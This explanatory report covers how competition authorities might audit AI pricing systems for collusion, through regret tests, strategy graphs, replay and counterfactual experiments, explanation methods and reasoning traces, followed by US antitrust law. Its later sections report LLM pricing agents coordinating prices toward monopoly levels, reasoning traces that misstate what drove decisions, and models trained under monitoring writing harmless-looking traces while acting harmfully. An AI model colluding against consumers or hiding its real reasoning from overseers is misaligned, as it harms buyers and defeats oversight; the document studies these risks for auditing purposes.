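Suppose a seller charges either 2 or 3. In half the rounds it charges 3 and sells 40 units, and it would have sold 90 at 2. In the other half it charges 2 and sells 60 units, and it would have sold 10 at 3. The table shows its profit per round for different unit costs.

| Price charged | Actual profit, unit cost 1 | Profit at the other price, unit cost 1 | Actual profit, unit cost 1.5 | Profit at the other price, unit cost 1.5 |
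|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

At a unit cost of 1, the seller would have earned 10 more in each round where it charged 3 if it had charged 2 instead. Those were half the rounds, and it had no reason to change its price of 2 in the others, so its average regret is 5 a round. At a unit cost of 1.5, both prices were the best available, so its regret is zero.

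The break-even cost is 1.2, at which charging either 3 or 2 would have earned 72 in the first half of the rounds. Each 0.1 reduction in cost below that adds 2.5 to the regret. The same log can therefore point to collusion or to competition, depending on the cost, which it does not record.

When the authority does not know the seller's cost exactly, Hartline and colleagues have it set a range of plausible costs and use the one that makes the regret smallest, which favors the seller. If the authority knows only that the cost lies between 1 and 1.5, this seller passes.

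Regret can also come from prices that are too low. If its cost is above 1.8, this seller should have charged 3 in the rounds when it charged 2. At a cost of 2, its average regret is again 5. The auditor can tell from the best replacement price whether the seller charged too much or too little, but not from the total regret alone.

### Sales at prices the seller did not charge

The example assumes the auditor knows how much the seller would have sold at the other price. A real log contains only the sales at the price the seller charged. Hartline and colleagues estimate the missing sales using small random experiments. In each round, the algorithm assigns a probability to every price and then draws a price using those probabilities. The log has to record the probabilities, the price drawn and the sales.

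Suppose the algorithm charges 3 90% of the time and 2 the other 10%, choosing at random. When it charges 2 and sells 90 units, the auditor divides 90 by 0.1 and records 900 for the price of 2. When it charges 3, the auditor records zero for the price of 2. Over many rounds these entries average 90, which is the correct sales figure for that price. The auditor needs many entries because each one is far from 90.

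An algorithm that does not already experiment can pick a price at random in a small share of rounds. If the seller in the example had a unit cost of 1.5 and charged the wrong price in a tenth of rounds, it would lose 1.5 a round out of an average profit of 45. That loss seems tolerable because it lets the seller prove its innocence, though some firms would surely object.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Hartline and colleagues give a formula for a number of rounds that is guaranteed to be enough. Suppose the seller in the example has at most 100 customers a round and gives each price at least a 10% chance. The formula then gives about 71 million rounds for an audit that passes the seller with 95% confidence if its regret is 2.5 or less, and fails it with the same confidence if its regret is 5 or more. At one price every five minutes, that would take more than 670 years. An online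 shop that drew a new price for each of 200,000 daily visitors would need about a year. If the minimum chance for each price were only 1%, the number of rounds would be 84 times higher. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but a single petrol station is a poor candidate for this test.

The log may also lack the probability that the algorithm would choose each price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that an auditor can estimate these probabilities from how often each price appears within a period, provided that the algorithm changes slowly. This could help with LLM agents, which normally produce a price without stating how likely they were to choose another one. But an agent that suddenly changes its approach after rereading its notes would not meet this condition.

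The 2025 version mainly changes how the test treats prices that the seller never tries. The original test required the seller to have some chance of choosing each price in every round, which does not suit a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The new version lets the shop leave out 3.00, but makes the assumption least favourable to the shop. Since a higher price should not attract more customers, the auditor assumes that 3.00 would have sold as many units as 2.99. If the seller has tried no lower price either, the auditor assumes that every possible customer would have bought at the untried price. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret.

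This assumption adds at most a cent per sale for the shop, but it adds far more for a seller that does not experiment at all. If the seller in the worked example always charged 3 in the first kind of round and 2 in the second, the auditor would have to assume that it could have charged 3 in the second kind and still sold all 60 units. At a unit cost of 1.5, its estimated regret would then be 30 a round, although its true regret is zero. So the refinement makes it easier for a seller to avoid a few prices but not to avoid experimenting, and a competitive firm whose software has never experimented would probably fail.

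### When the authority does not know the costs

Hartline and colleagues tested what happens when an authority is unsure of a seller's costs. In each of 100 simulations, two Q-learning programs without memory, with true unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, competed for a million rounds. In most runs the programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55.

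The audit worked when the authority knew the costs. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 a round, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only about 0.003, so an authority that considered 0.3 plausible would have passed a seller whose prices were about 20% too high. The programs had settled on these prices without anyone lying about costs, and the prices would have been competitive for a product with higher costs.

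As a remedy, Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. Invoices may be enough for a reseller of phone chargers, but a hotel's costs are harder to establish. The cost of selling a room now includes losing the chance to sell it later to someone who would pay more, and that chance changes with every booking. The audit assumes one fixed unit cost throughout the log, so a hotel's log would have to be split into periods within which costs are similar, each containing less data.

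A seller can also have high regret without colluding. A new shop might keep its prices low for six months to attract regular customers, and the formula would count the lost profit as regret because it gives no credit for customers who return. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who do not maximise profit may fail the test, but do not consider this a serious problem, since firms use pricing algorithms to maximise profit and good ones are easy to find. That answer works better for a seller with a badly designed algorithm than for the new shop, which has a sensible reason for its prices.

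The opposite error can occur if the authority audits only one seller. Suppose one station charges a high price and another charges nearly as much because that is its best reply. The second station has no regret, although its customers pay too much. The two stations cannot both have near-zero regret while their prices stay above the competitive level, so the authority needs logs from both. It should also repeat the audit, because a pass applies only to the period in the log. A seller could toss a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and it would rightly pass for a period in which it ran the competitive one.

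### Strategy graphs

An authority that cannot find out a firm's costs may still be able to query its pricing system. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) study an auditor who has copies of two competing systems, frozen so that they no longer learn. For every pair of prices the sellers might have charged yesterday, the auditor looks up what each system would charge today and draws an arrow from yesterday's pair to today's. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs, each with one outgoing arrow. The arrows eventually lead to a pair that points back to itself or to a repeating cycle of pairs, and prices settle there.

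The shape of the graph depends on how the systems treat price cuts. In a competitive example with three prices and nine pairs, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair where both sellers charge the low price. In a collusive example, prices settle at a high pair, but seven of the other eight pairs lead first to the low pair and only then back up. The low pair is the punishment, and it forms a bottleneck in the graph.

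Eschenbaum and Meylahn turned this into measurements. One counts the pairs with a path that runs through the busiest bottleneck, another counts the arrows that lead directly to the place where prices settle, and a third is the average number of steps to get there. They chose the measures by studying all 101 equilibria of the three-price game, then tested them on 1,800 pairs of policies that Q-learning programs had learned with 15 prices.

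The profit gain, the measure of collusion that Calvano and colleagues used, had a correlation of 0.67 with the bottleneck, −0.67 with direct arrivals and 0.57 with the number of steps. The bottleneck therefore accounts for a little less than half of the variation in profit gains. The pattern was much clearer in the most collusive cases. Among programs that put a high value on future profit and had profit gains above 80%, the median bottleneck lay on the paths of 223 of a possible 224 pairs.

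Two further experiments support the result. A different learning algorithm produced similar correlations over 600 runs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also split up programs that had trained together and paired each with one it had not trained with, which cut the average profit gain from 65% to 14%. The bottleneck and direct-arrival measures still distinguished collusive pairs from competitive ones fairly well.

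These measures are attractive because the auditor needs to know only which pair of prices leads to which, not the prices themselves, sales figures, costs or an estimate of the competitive price. Calibrated regret, by contrast, requires good information on costs but no access to the system.

The graph is still only a screen, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn say it "is not a finding of collusion". They offer no threshold that applies across markets. A bottleneck might come from an operational constraint, such as a rule that resets the price whenever data are missing. The graph's shape also does not show whether prices settle at a high level, although an auditor with working copies could easily check. The measures miss collusion in which a single price cut ends cooperation forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that look competitive contain such a threat, although learned policies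 rarely did.

The method would be hard to apply to an LLM agent. With three sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of two rounds, there are already 11.4 million possible price histories. The agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues received up to 100 rounds of history and their own written notes, so nobody could list every situation they might face. An agent may also give different prices in the same situation, so its response can't be drawn as a single arrow. Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest testing a sample of situations, but warn that the sample may miss the responses that reveal a bottleneck.

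### Whether an authority still needs to open the system

Hartline (2026) argues in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that regulation should rely only on observable data rather than access to source code. That would protect trade secrets and leave firms free to improve their algorithms. He adds that inspecting the code of a Q-learning program that had learned to collude would reveal no intent to do so. The 2024 paper also argues against testing a system on simulated inputs. An auditor can try only a few of the situations that occur in a real market, and a firm could design its system to behave well in tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

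These are good reasons to start with the log. In a market with millions of sales and well-known costs, an authority could use calibrated regret to identify a seller whose prices need explaining, even if the seller's system is completely opaque. A low result for every seller would be fairly strong evidence that they were not colluding in the way the test defines. Few markets meet those conditions, and no authority has yet reported using the test in a case.

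Some access to the system also makes the test's weaknesses easier to fix. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest in a footnote that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the unit cost that each customer enters. In the worked example, that log entry would show whether the seller's software was using a cost of 1 or 1.5. The authority would still have to check that the seller had entered its true cost and that the log came from the system that actually set the prices. In their 2026 paper on regulation, Hartline and colleagues propose a safe harbour for algorithms that pass the test, but also closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. Conjeaud and colleagues also favour examining inputs, because collusion in their simulations depended strongly on what the programs used to set their prices.

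All of these tests are designed to detect collusion. An authority could not use them to find out whether a platform's ranking system had learned to demote sellers who also trade elsewhere, since that conduct need not involve the platform's own prices. Predatory pricing might show up as regret, since it sacrifices profit, but so would a clearance sale or a poor pricing algorithm. The authority would need other evidence to tell them apart.

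The tests also do not show why a system set a particular price. High regret may arise because the system learned to avoid price wars, because it learned incorrectly, or because a manager told it never to charge less than 3. Customers pay the same in each case, but the authority would need a different remedy and perhaps a different defendant. Low regret does not explain the price either. Suppose that, judging by the hotel chain's log, £118 was the most profitable price for the double room in Leeds on that Tuesday, given what rivals were charging. The authority would have no sign that the agent had passed up a profitable price cut, but it still would not know whether the agent had reacted to a conference in the city, a competitor's price increase or a warning in its own notes.

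## Examining and experimenting on the AI system itself

An authority with a working copy of the hotel chain's agent can try to find out why the agent charged £118. It can run the copy without information about the conference, the competitor's price increase or the warning in the agent's notes, and see whether the price changes. Investigators first have to know what the system was for, what information it used and whether their copy behaves like the one that set the price.

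### Documents, engineers and code

The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021), a paper on how algorithms can harm competition and consumers, advises investigators to get the firm's documents before they examine the code. Useful documents cover the system's business purpose, its design and performance targets, what it was trained to maximise, and any audits the firm has already run. The OECD also suggests looking at supplier contracts and debugging reports, and interviewing the engineers.

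The authority can use documents and interviews to learn the system's goal, what data it receives and who chose them. It may also learn how staff reacted to earlier versions. If a hotel manager rejected a version because it kept undercutting the hotel across the street, that is evidence about the manager, regardless of what the final version does. But these sources only reveal what people believed about the system, and those beliefs may have been wrong.

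The next step is static analysis, which means examining code without running it. The investigator examines the source code, the settings and, for a learning system, the reward it learned to maximise, then lists the system's inputs, fixed rules and goals. This would reveal a rule that names a competitor, like the one in the poster cartel, or a simple scoring formula. In the Italian Amazon case, according to the OECD, the score that decided which offer won the Buy Box was apparently a weighted sum of five variables.

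Investigators should pay particular attention to the reward the software learned from. If the software at one petrol station learned from the combined profit of both stations, an investigator could object to that reward without running the software. But most systems will have a more innocent goal, such as the owner's own long-run profit. The Q-learning programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues had that goal and still learned to punish price cuts. The CMA adds that static methods, which examine a program without running it, miss how the program interacts with its surroundings. It also points out that malicious code has survived in open-source software that anyone can read.

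### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, the auditor runs the preserved version of the system on the inputs in its decision log and compares the result with the logged price. Suppose the logged price is £118 and the system has no randomness. If the replay also produces £118, the copy, the inputs and the log probably belong together. If it produces £105, the firm may have supplied the wrong version or left out an input, or a member of staff may have overridden the price.

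LLM agents complicate this because they choose their words partly at random. Setting a number called a seed can fix the random choices, but not always. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, gave pairs of identical agents the same inputs and seeds. The two copies agreed in 94% to 98% of calls when the researchers ran open models on their own servers, but in only 23% to 45% when they used models through OpenAI's online service.

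A single mismatch therefore means little if the hotel chain rents its model. The auditor should replay the decision perhaps 200 times. If most of the prices fall between £112 and £122, the original £118 was an ordinary result for that system on that day. If none is above £105, the firm needs to explain the original price. Each replay must also give the agent the stored results of its web searches, since a live search would return today's prices.

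A successful replay confirms what the system did and that the authority has the right copy to experiment on. It does not show why the price was £118 or whether the inputs in the log were true.

### Changing the inputs

Black-box testing means feeding a system chosen inputs and studying only its outputs. The auditor might rerun the Tuesday decision without the conference. If the average price drops to £98, the conference mattered. If it stays at £118, the conference may still have mattered, because the competitor's price increase might have been enough alone to produce that price. To find out, the auditor has to rerun the decision without each of them separately, and then without both.

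This works for rankings as well as prices. To find out whether a platform's software demotes sellers who also trade on a rival platform, an auditor could create two sellers that differ only in that respect and compare their positions. If the one trading on both platforms consistently ranks lower over many searches and products, the software is demoting it, even if nobody can explain how the software learned to do so. The auditor would have to watch for proxies, though, because the software might have no field for "sells elsewhere" but use a stock level that falls whenever a seller makes a sale on another site.

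Firms can also test a live system with a randomised controlled trial, in which randomly chosen customers get an altered version. The CMA thinks this may be the most effective method for many systems. Online firms already run many such trials, so an authority might be able to reuse the results. These trials are less useful for investigating collusion, because they compare groups of customers, while collusion depends on how competitors react.

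Testers cannot try every combination of inputs. A system with ten inputs that can each take ten values has ten billion combinations, and the OECD warns that a test explains little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly from those tested. Some combinations are also unrealistic, such as an almost empty hotel on the night of a big concert, and a learning system may react oddly to a situation unlike anything in its training. More generally, a system may behave differently during a test than in normal use.

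### Cutting a rival's price in a copy of the market

To find out whether two systems are keeping prices high through the threat of retaliation, the auditor has to see what happens when one of them cuts its price. Tran and Yu designed an experiment for this, which an authority could adapt to the hotels in Leeds. Suppose that on Tuesday 3 March the chain charged £118 and its rival £120.

1. Restore both hotels' pricing systems as they were that day, including their settings, price histories and notes.
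2. Make two copies of this market with the same costs, the same customer demand and the same random seeds.
3. Leave one copy alone. In the other, force the rival to charge £108 for one day, a cut of £12.
4. Let both copies run for another week or so, and compare the chain's prices and the rival's profits.

The auditor can express the chain's reaction as a single number:

response = (chain's price in the unchanged copy − its price in the changed copy) ÷ size of the rival's cut

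If the chain's price the next day is still £118 in the unchanged copy, the possible results include these:

| Chain's price after the cut | Response | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| £118 | 0 | It ignores the cut |
| £114 | 0.33 | It follows partway, as a competitive seller might |
| £106 | 1 | It matches the cut in full |
| £100 | 1.5 | It punishes the cut by going further |

Competitive sellers also respond to a rival's price cut, so a response above zero is not suspicious in itself. In Tran and Yu's simulated market, a seller that cares only about today's profit cuts its price by 29% to 44% as much as its rival did, because the two compete for the same customers. The auditor needs to calculate this competitive response first and then compare the actual response with it.

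The auditor also has to check whether the price cut was profitable. Suppose the rival normally sells 50 rooms a night at a margin of £100, earning £5,000. The cut reduces its margin to £88 but raises its sales to 65 rooms, so it earns £720 more that night. The chain then retaliates, and the rival sells only 45 rooms at its usual margin on each of the next two nights, which costs it £1,000. The rival has lost £280 by cutting its price, so it has a good reason not to do it again. If the cut had brought sales to 70 rooms, the rival would have gained £160. Researchers running a simulation know how customers respond to prices, but an authority would have to estimate this and should check whether its conclusion holds under other plausible estimates.

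"Holding demand fixed" also needs care, because a rival's price cut takes bookings from the chain, and the chain's system might lower its price merely because it has more empty rooms. The auditor could run the experiment twice, once with the chain's bookings held fixed and once with guests free to switch. If the price falls in both runs, the system is reacting to the rival's price itself.

Tran and Yu show why this effort can be worthwhile. They trained a small open language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either a "copycat" rival that repeated the agent's last price or a "cheater" that frequently undercut it. They then paired trained agents with copies of themselves. In the runs they compare most closely, both kinds of pair had similar prices and profits, charging about twice their cost and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit. After a forced 10% price cut, the copycat-trained agents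 did not respond, and the cut was profitable. The cheater-trained agents matched the cut in full and kept their prices down, so the cut lost money.

The model, the learning method and the reward were the same in both cases, so an auditor could not have told them apart by reading the code either. Records of which rivals the agents had trained against might have given a clue. The threat was weak. Only four of nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and in further tests cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. An auditor should therefore try cuts of several sizes, and keep some in place for several days, because a system might punish only a persistent undercutter.

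Ordinary price data cannot replace the experiment. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival did, and saw this as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu found a similar pattern in an agent instructed to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish anyone.

### What the firm must have kept

The experiment in Leeds would be possible only if somebody had kept:

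- the exact version of the model in use that day, with its settings and prompt
- the agent's price history and its notes to itself
- every input as the system received it, including competitors' prices, bookings, costs and the results of web searches
- any rules applied after the agent chose a price, such as a minimum price or a manager's override
- the random seeds, if the system used them
- the same material for the rival's system.

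If the rival's system is missing, the auditor can still write a script that cuts the rival's price and see how the chain reacts. But the auditor cannot learn how the rival would have replied, so the later days of the simulation become guesswork. If seeds are missing, more runs can make up for them.

A missing model is harder to replace. If an authority tested the supplier's current version instead, it could clear a firm that had charged too much or accuse one that had not, because models can respond differently to the same prompt. The prompt that mentioned undercutting led GPT-4 agents to price above the competitive level, but when Garra gave it to DeepSeek-V3.1, only 29% of runs ended above that level.

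The CMA suggests that, instead of handing over a copy of its system, a firm could let auditors query the system through a programming interface or place it in a secure environment run by a third party. Either option would protect trade secrets, and two competing hotels might accept it more readily than an exchange of software. The auditor would still need assurance that the system behind the interface was the one from March.

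### Partial dependence, LIME and Shapley values

Data scientists have standard tools for estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. A simple formula shows how they work, and why they can disagree. Suppose the chain's system sets its price like this:

price = £58 + £0.70 × rooms already booked + the booking site's commission

On an average day the hotel has 40 rooms booked and pays £8 commission, so the price is £94. On the Tuesday it has 60 rooms booked and pays £18, so the price is £118. The system also receives the rival's price but does not use it. The auditor does not know the formula and has to work from inputs and outputs.

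Partial dependence measures how the average price changes with one input. The auditor takes a thousand past decisions, sets the number of rooms booked to 40 in all of them and averages the prices the system would set, then repeats this with 60. The average rises by £14. However, opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a system responded to a rival's increase by raising its price by £10 on half of all days and lowering it by £10 on the others, the average would not change.

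*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which explains a single prediction from any classifier by fitting a simple model around it. The auditor makes many small changes to Tuesday's inputs, records the resulting prices and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to them. Here the auditor would find that each extra room booked adds £0.70 to the price and each extra pound of commission adds £1.

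Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a price, the auditor reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected price. The Shapley value is the average of these movements over every possible order. For a formula that simply adds its inputs, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, explain, the basic version reduces to:

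contribution = weight × (value that day − average value)

The 20 extra rooms therefore contribute £14 and the extra commission £10, which together make up the whole £24 difference.

Another version, called conditional, also credits each input for what it reveals about the others. Suppose the rival's price always rises and falls with the chain's bookings, because both depend on how busy Leeds is. Anyone who knows the rival's price can then work out the bookings, so the £14 is split equally between the two inputs.

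| Input | Partial dependence | LIME | Basic Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms booked | £14 | £0.70 per room | £14 | £7 |
| Commission | £10 | £1 per £1 | £10 | £10 |
| Rival's price, which the system ignores | £0 | £0 | £0 | £7 |

Rooms booked ranks first under two of the methods, and commission ranks first under the other two. None of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. LIME measures the effect of a small change, while the basic Shapley values divide up the difference from an average day. The two experts in the Trivago case disagreed for a similar reason.

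The choice could matter a great deal in a collusion case, because the conditional version makes it look as if the chain followed its rival. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real health data when they trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and the conditional version still attributed part of the predictions to that index. To find out whether a system used the rival's price, an auditor should choose the basic version, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes as true to the model's own formula. The conditional version can help an auditor who suspects that a firm removed competitors' prices from the inputs but left in something that reveals them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes further variants.

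Specialists have no agreed way to settle such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people relied on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. In a dispute, the firm and the authority could each pick the method that suited them, so both sides should agree on the question and the method before anyone sees the results.

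Even an agreed method may not reveal how a system would react to a rival's price cut. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a family of methods that includes common versions of Shapley values can give an input the same score in models that respond to it differently. An auditor who looked only at the score might do no better than guessing. The theorem does not show how often this happens in real pricing systems, but an auditor with a working copy of the system can avoid the risk by changing the rival's price in the inputs and observing the response.

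### Prompts and tool calls

An LLM agent leaves some records that older pricing software does not. Its system prompt contains the standing instructions from the firm or its supplier. Its tool-call records list each time it used another program, for example to look up a rival's price or change its own. Ordinary software can write these records automatically, so they do not depend on what the agent says it did. They might show that the agent looked up a rival's price at 9:02 and raised its own at 9:03, though that does not prove that one caused the other. But if the agent never looked up the rival's price, and its other inputs and notes did not contain it, the authority can rule out a direct reaction.

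The auditor can also vary the prompt while keeping everything else the same. If the chain's prompt includes "protect our premium position", the auditor could delete those words and run the agent another 200 times. A large fall in the price would show that the phrase mattered, but not that whoever wrote it expected this effect. A reassuring instruction doesn't prove much either. When Garra added a warning about collusion to the prompt, the warning reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not eliminate it.

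Some high prices may come from a misunderstanding. Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts in their pricing game by ten, which should lead a sensible seller to multiply its prices by ten and change nothing else. In six of the seven set-ups they tested with open models, the agents' prices moved relative to the competitive level, apparently because the agents were reacting to the size of the numbers instead of the market. An auditor could run a similar check by giving the AI the hotel's figures in pence instead of pounds.

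Stray numbers in a prompt can also affect prices. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 small trained agents, 12 of them kept to that price instead of the one they had learned. If the chain's prompt contained last year's average room rate as background, that figure might have affected its prices more than anything a competitor did.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while working towards a decision. If the agent wrote "a conference is driving up demand" just before it chose £118, the chain will be tempted to cite that as proof of an innocent reason for the price, while the authority will be tempted to cite a sentence such as "avoid a price war with the hotel opposite" as proof of wrongdoing.

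An agent's written plans can affect its prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' plans, those warning about price wars raised the next price, as described earlier, and those proposing to undercut the competitor lowered it by about 4 cents. The researchers also erased the agents' other notes each time, which may account for part of the effect. But erasing notes alone would not explain why the two kinds of plan moved prices in opposite directions.

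The text is still a poor guide to what an agent will do. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16%. When the researchers forced a price cut, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. An authority that searched the traces for "price war" would have found threats that some agents never carried out.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what nine language models wrote about their pricing with how they actually priced. They identified the causal relationships each model mentioned, such as a competitor's price influencing its own, and checked whether the pricing data showed the same relationships. GPT-5's writing matched its pricing best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, yet its profits in two-seller markets were 56% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68, and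 its profits were 98% of the way to the monopoly level. Across the nine models, there was no significant link between how well a model's writing matched its pricing and how competitive its prices were.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. That seems right, but reasoning traces can still be useful. The Claude models wrote openly about cooperating and then priced accordingly, so an investigator who read their reasoning could have spotted the coordination. The measure of intent was also crude. It classed a price as cooperative if it was clearly above the competitor's last price, so two sellers that held the same high price would have counted as neutral.

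Research outside pricing gives more reasons for caution. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt to answer a question but did not mention it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be more accurate when a model needs the written steps to do the task. A trace in which the agent works through a long revenue forecast may therefore deserve more trust than a one-sentence explanation of a simple price change. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that a correct answer can follow invalid reasoning even in school mathematics.

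A supplier might respond by citing a test in which its model's reasoning traces were accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that accuracy depends on the task and the form of the reasoning as well as the model, so such a test would not settle the matter. An auditor should also ask how the supplier trained the model, because earlier research showed that models whose reasoning was monitored during training can write harmless-looking traces while doing something harmful.

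Asking the agent afterwards to explain its decisions is even less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models failed to acknowledge that their own reasoning had influenced their answers. Fish and colleagues decided against asking their agents to describe their strategies, because other researchers had found that language models do this badly. If an investigator asked the hotel agent in December why it had raised a price in March, its answer would be a new explanation of the March record.

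The auditor can test a trace, however. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes one test, which is to change the factor that the trace presents as decisive and see whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. If the agent gave the conference as its reason, the auditor removes the conference from the agent's inputs. A fall in price from £118 to £98 supports the explanation, and no change counts against it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence run such checks and report the results. It adds that a trace can accurately reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong. For example, the agent might have raised its price because of the conference even though the conference had moved to Manchester.

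### Looking inside the model

White-box testing uses knowledge of a system's code, parameters or internal structure, most simply to choose better tests. Suppose the hotel's software ignores a rival's price cuts below 15% but starts a price war once a cut reaches 15%. An auditor who tried only 5% and 10% cuts would conclude that the software never retaliates. If the auditor had seen the threshold in the settings, they would try 14% and 16%. With a Q-learning program, the auditor could search its whole table of learned values for situations in which a rival's cut leads to a much lower price.

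A language model has no such table, only billions of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as an answer it is about to give. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for such patterns in nine open models working on seven sets of reasoning problems. The models often settled on an answer at a different point from where it appeared in the text. The most common mismatch was that a model had already settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out.

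If the chain argued that its agent had weighed up the conference before choosing £118, an expert might be able to use the study's method to show that the agent had settled on the price before it mentioned the conference. This evidence would be far from conclusive, because the study measured when an answer formed, not everything the model had taken into account, and its method may miss information spread across the network. The study also covered fairly small models on benchmark problems, so researchers would first have to show that the method works for prices.

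The OECD wrote in 2023 that nobody had a concrete way to understand the most complex models completely. Interpretability methods can now provide evidence about particular steps in a model's work, but they can't fully explain why it set a price. The expert also needs access to the model's internal activity. If the hotel chain rents its model, it may have to ask the developer to do the analysis, and the developer may have an interest in the result.

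### What an authority can find out without an explanation

The authority can now test whether the conference, the competitor's increase and the warning in the notes contributed to the £118. It can leave in or take out each of these possible causes, which gives eight combinations, and running each combination 200 times takes 1,600 runs. Suppose the average is £118 with all three present, £98 without only the conference, £114 without only the competitor's increase, £118 without only the warning, and £94 with all three removed. If the other combinations fit the same pattern, the authority can conclude that the conference added about £20 and the competitor's increase about £4, without having to explain how the model represents a conference.

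An authority can answer many competition questions this way. It can find out whether prices would have been lower without competitors' data, whether the system retaliates against a price cut, and whether a ranking changes when a seller joins a rival platform. It can also check the firm's own explanation. If the chain blames higher costs, the auditor can rerun the system with the old costs. These questions are all about how the system responds to changes, so the authority needs a faithful working copy and good records more than a theory of the model. Calibrated regret requires even less, because an auditor can calculate it from the log and a reasonable estimate of costs.

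Experiments are less helpful if the authority wants to know why training produced a particular strategy, or what the system would do in situations that nobody has tried. Understanding the system's inner workings would be most valuable for these questions. It might reveal, for example, that the agent would start a price war if a new hotel opened nearby, before one had opened. No test of the system can show whether the manager knew what the system was doing.

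## Proving an infringement when no person decided

Suppose the owners of the two petrol stations each bought a pricing agent, from different suppliers and without consulting each other. Margins rose, and an authority obtained working copies of both agents. Its experiments show that each agent responds to the other's price cuts with deeper cuts, so undercutting loses money. They also show that drivers pay about 5 cents a litre too much. Neither owner knew any of this. The audit has gone about as well as it could, but the authority still has to show that someone broke the law.

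### What counts as an agreement in the United States

American courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Cartel members usually communicate, then adopt such strategies, which raise prices. Courts treat only the communication as illegal because they cannot see a manager's strategy, and the same price increase might be a response to higher costs.

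Programs that see only prices, sales and other ordinary market data have not communicated in this sense. Harrington argues that their owners have no common understanding either, if they chose the programs separately and did not foresee the result. He also doubts that the programs themselves agreed, drawing on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. A person could answer questions in Chinese by following a detailed rule book without understanding any Chinese. Programs might likewise coordinate prices without understanding that they were doing so. Searle's argument is disputed, but a court that rejected it would still have to find that each program understood what the other intended.

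A court may never have to settle this, because full knowledge would not make the conduct illegal. Posner wrote in 2010 that a firm may lawfully raise its price expecting its competitors to follow, and fearing the consequences if they do not, provided they have not communicated about it. A manager who buys software because she expects it to avoid price wars seems to be in the same position. In 2017 the US Justice Department also thought that competitors who independently adopted similar pricing algorithms were unlikely to be liable, even if the algorithms made their prices more interdependent.

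Knowledge matters more when someone has proposed a common plan. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as addressees and asked each to impose a minimum ticket price on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the plan, because each knew that it called for joint action and went along with it. A software supplier might be making the same kind of proposal if it told every hotel in town that its product works best when they all follow its recommendations.

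### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two US appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about hotels that took price recommendations from the same supplier, Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had adopted Cendyn's software at different times over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004. Each gave Cendyn its own private data on prices and occupancy, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another.

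The Ninth Circuit had no doubt that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But the guests had dropped that claim on appeal and argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The court ruled against them because nothing in the licences, or in how they operated, restrained a hotel's ability to compete. The American Antitrust Institute asked for a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, without success (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

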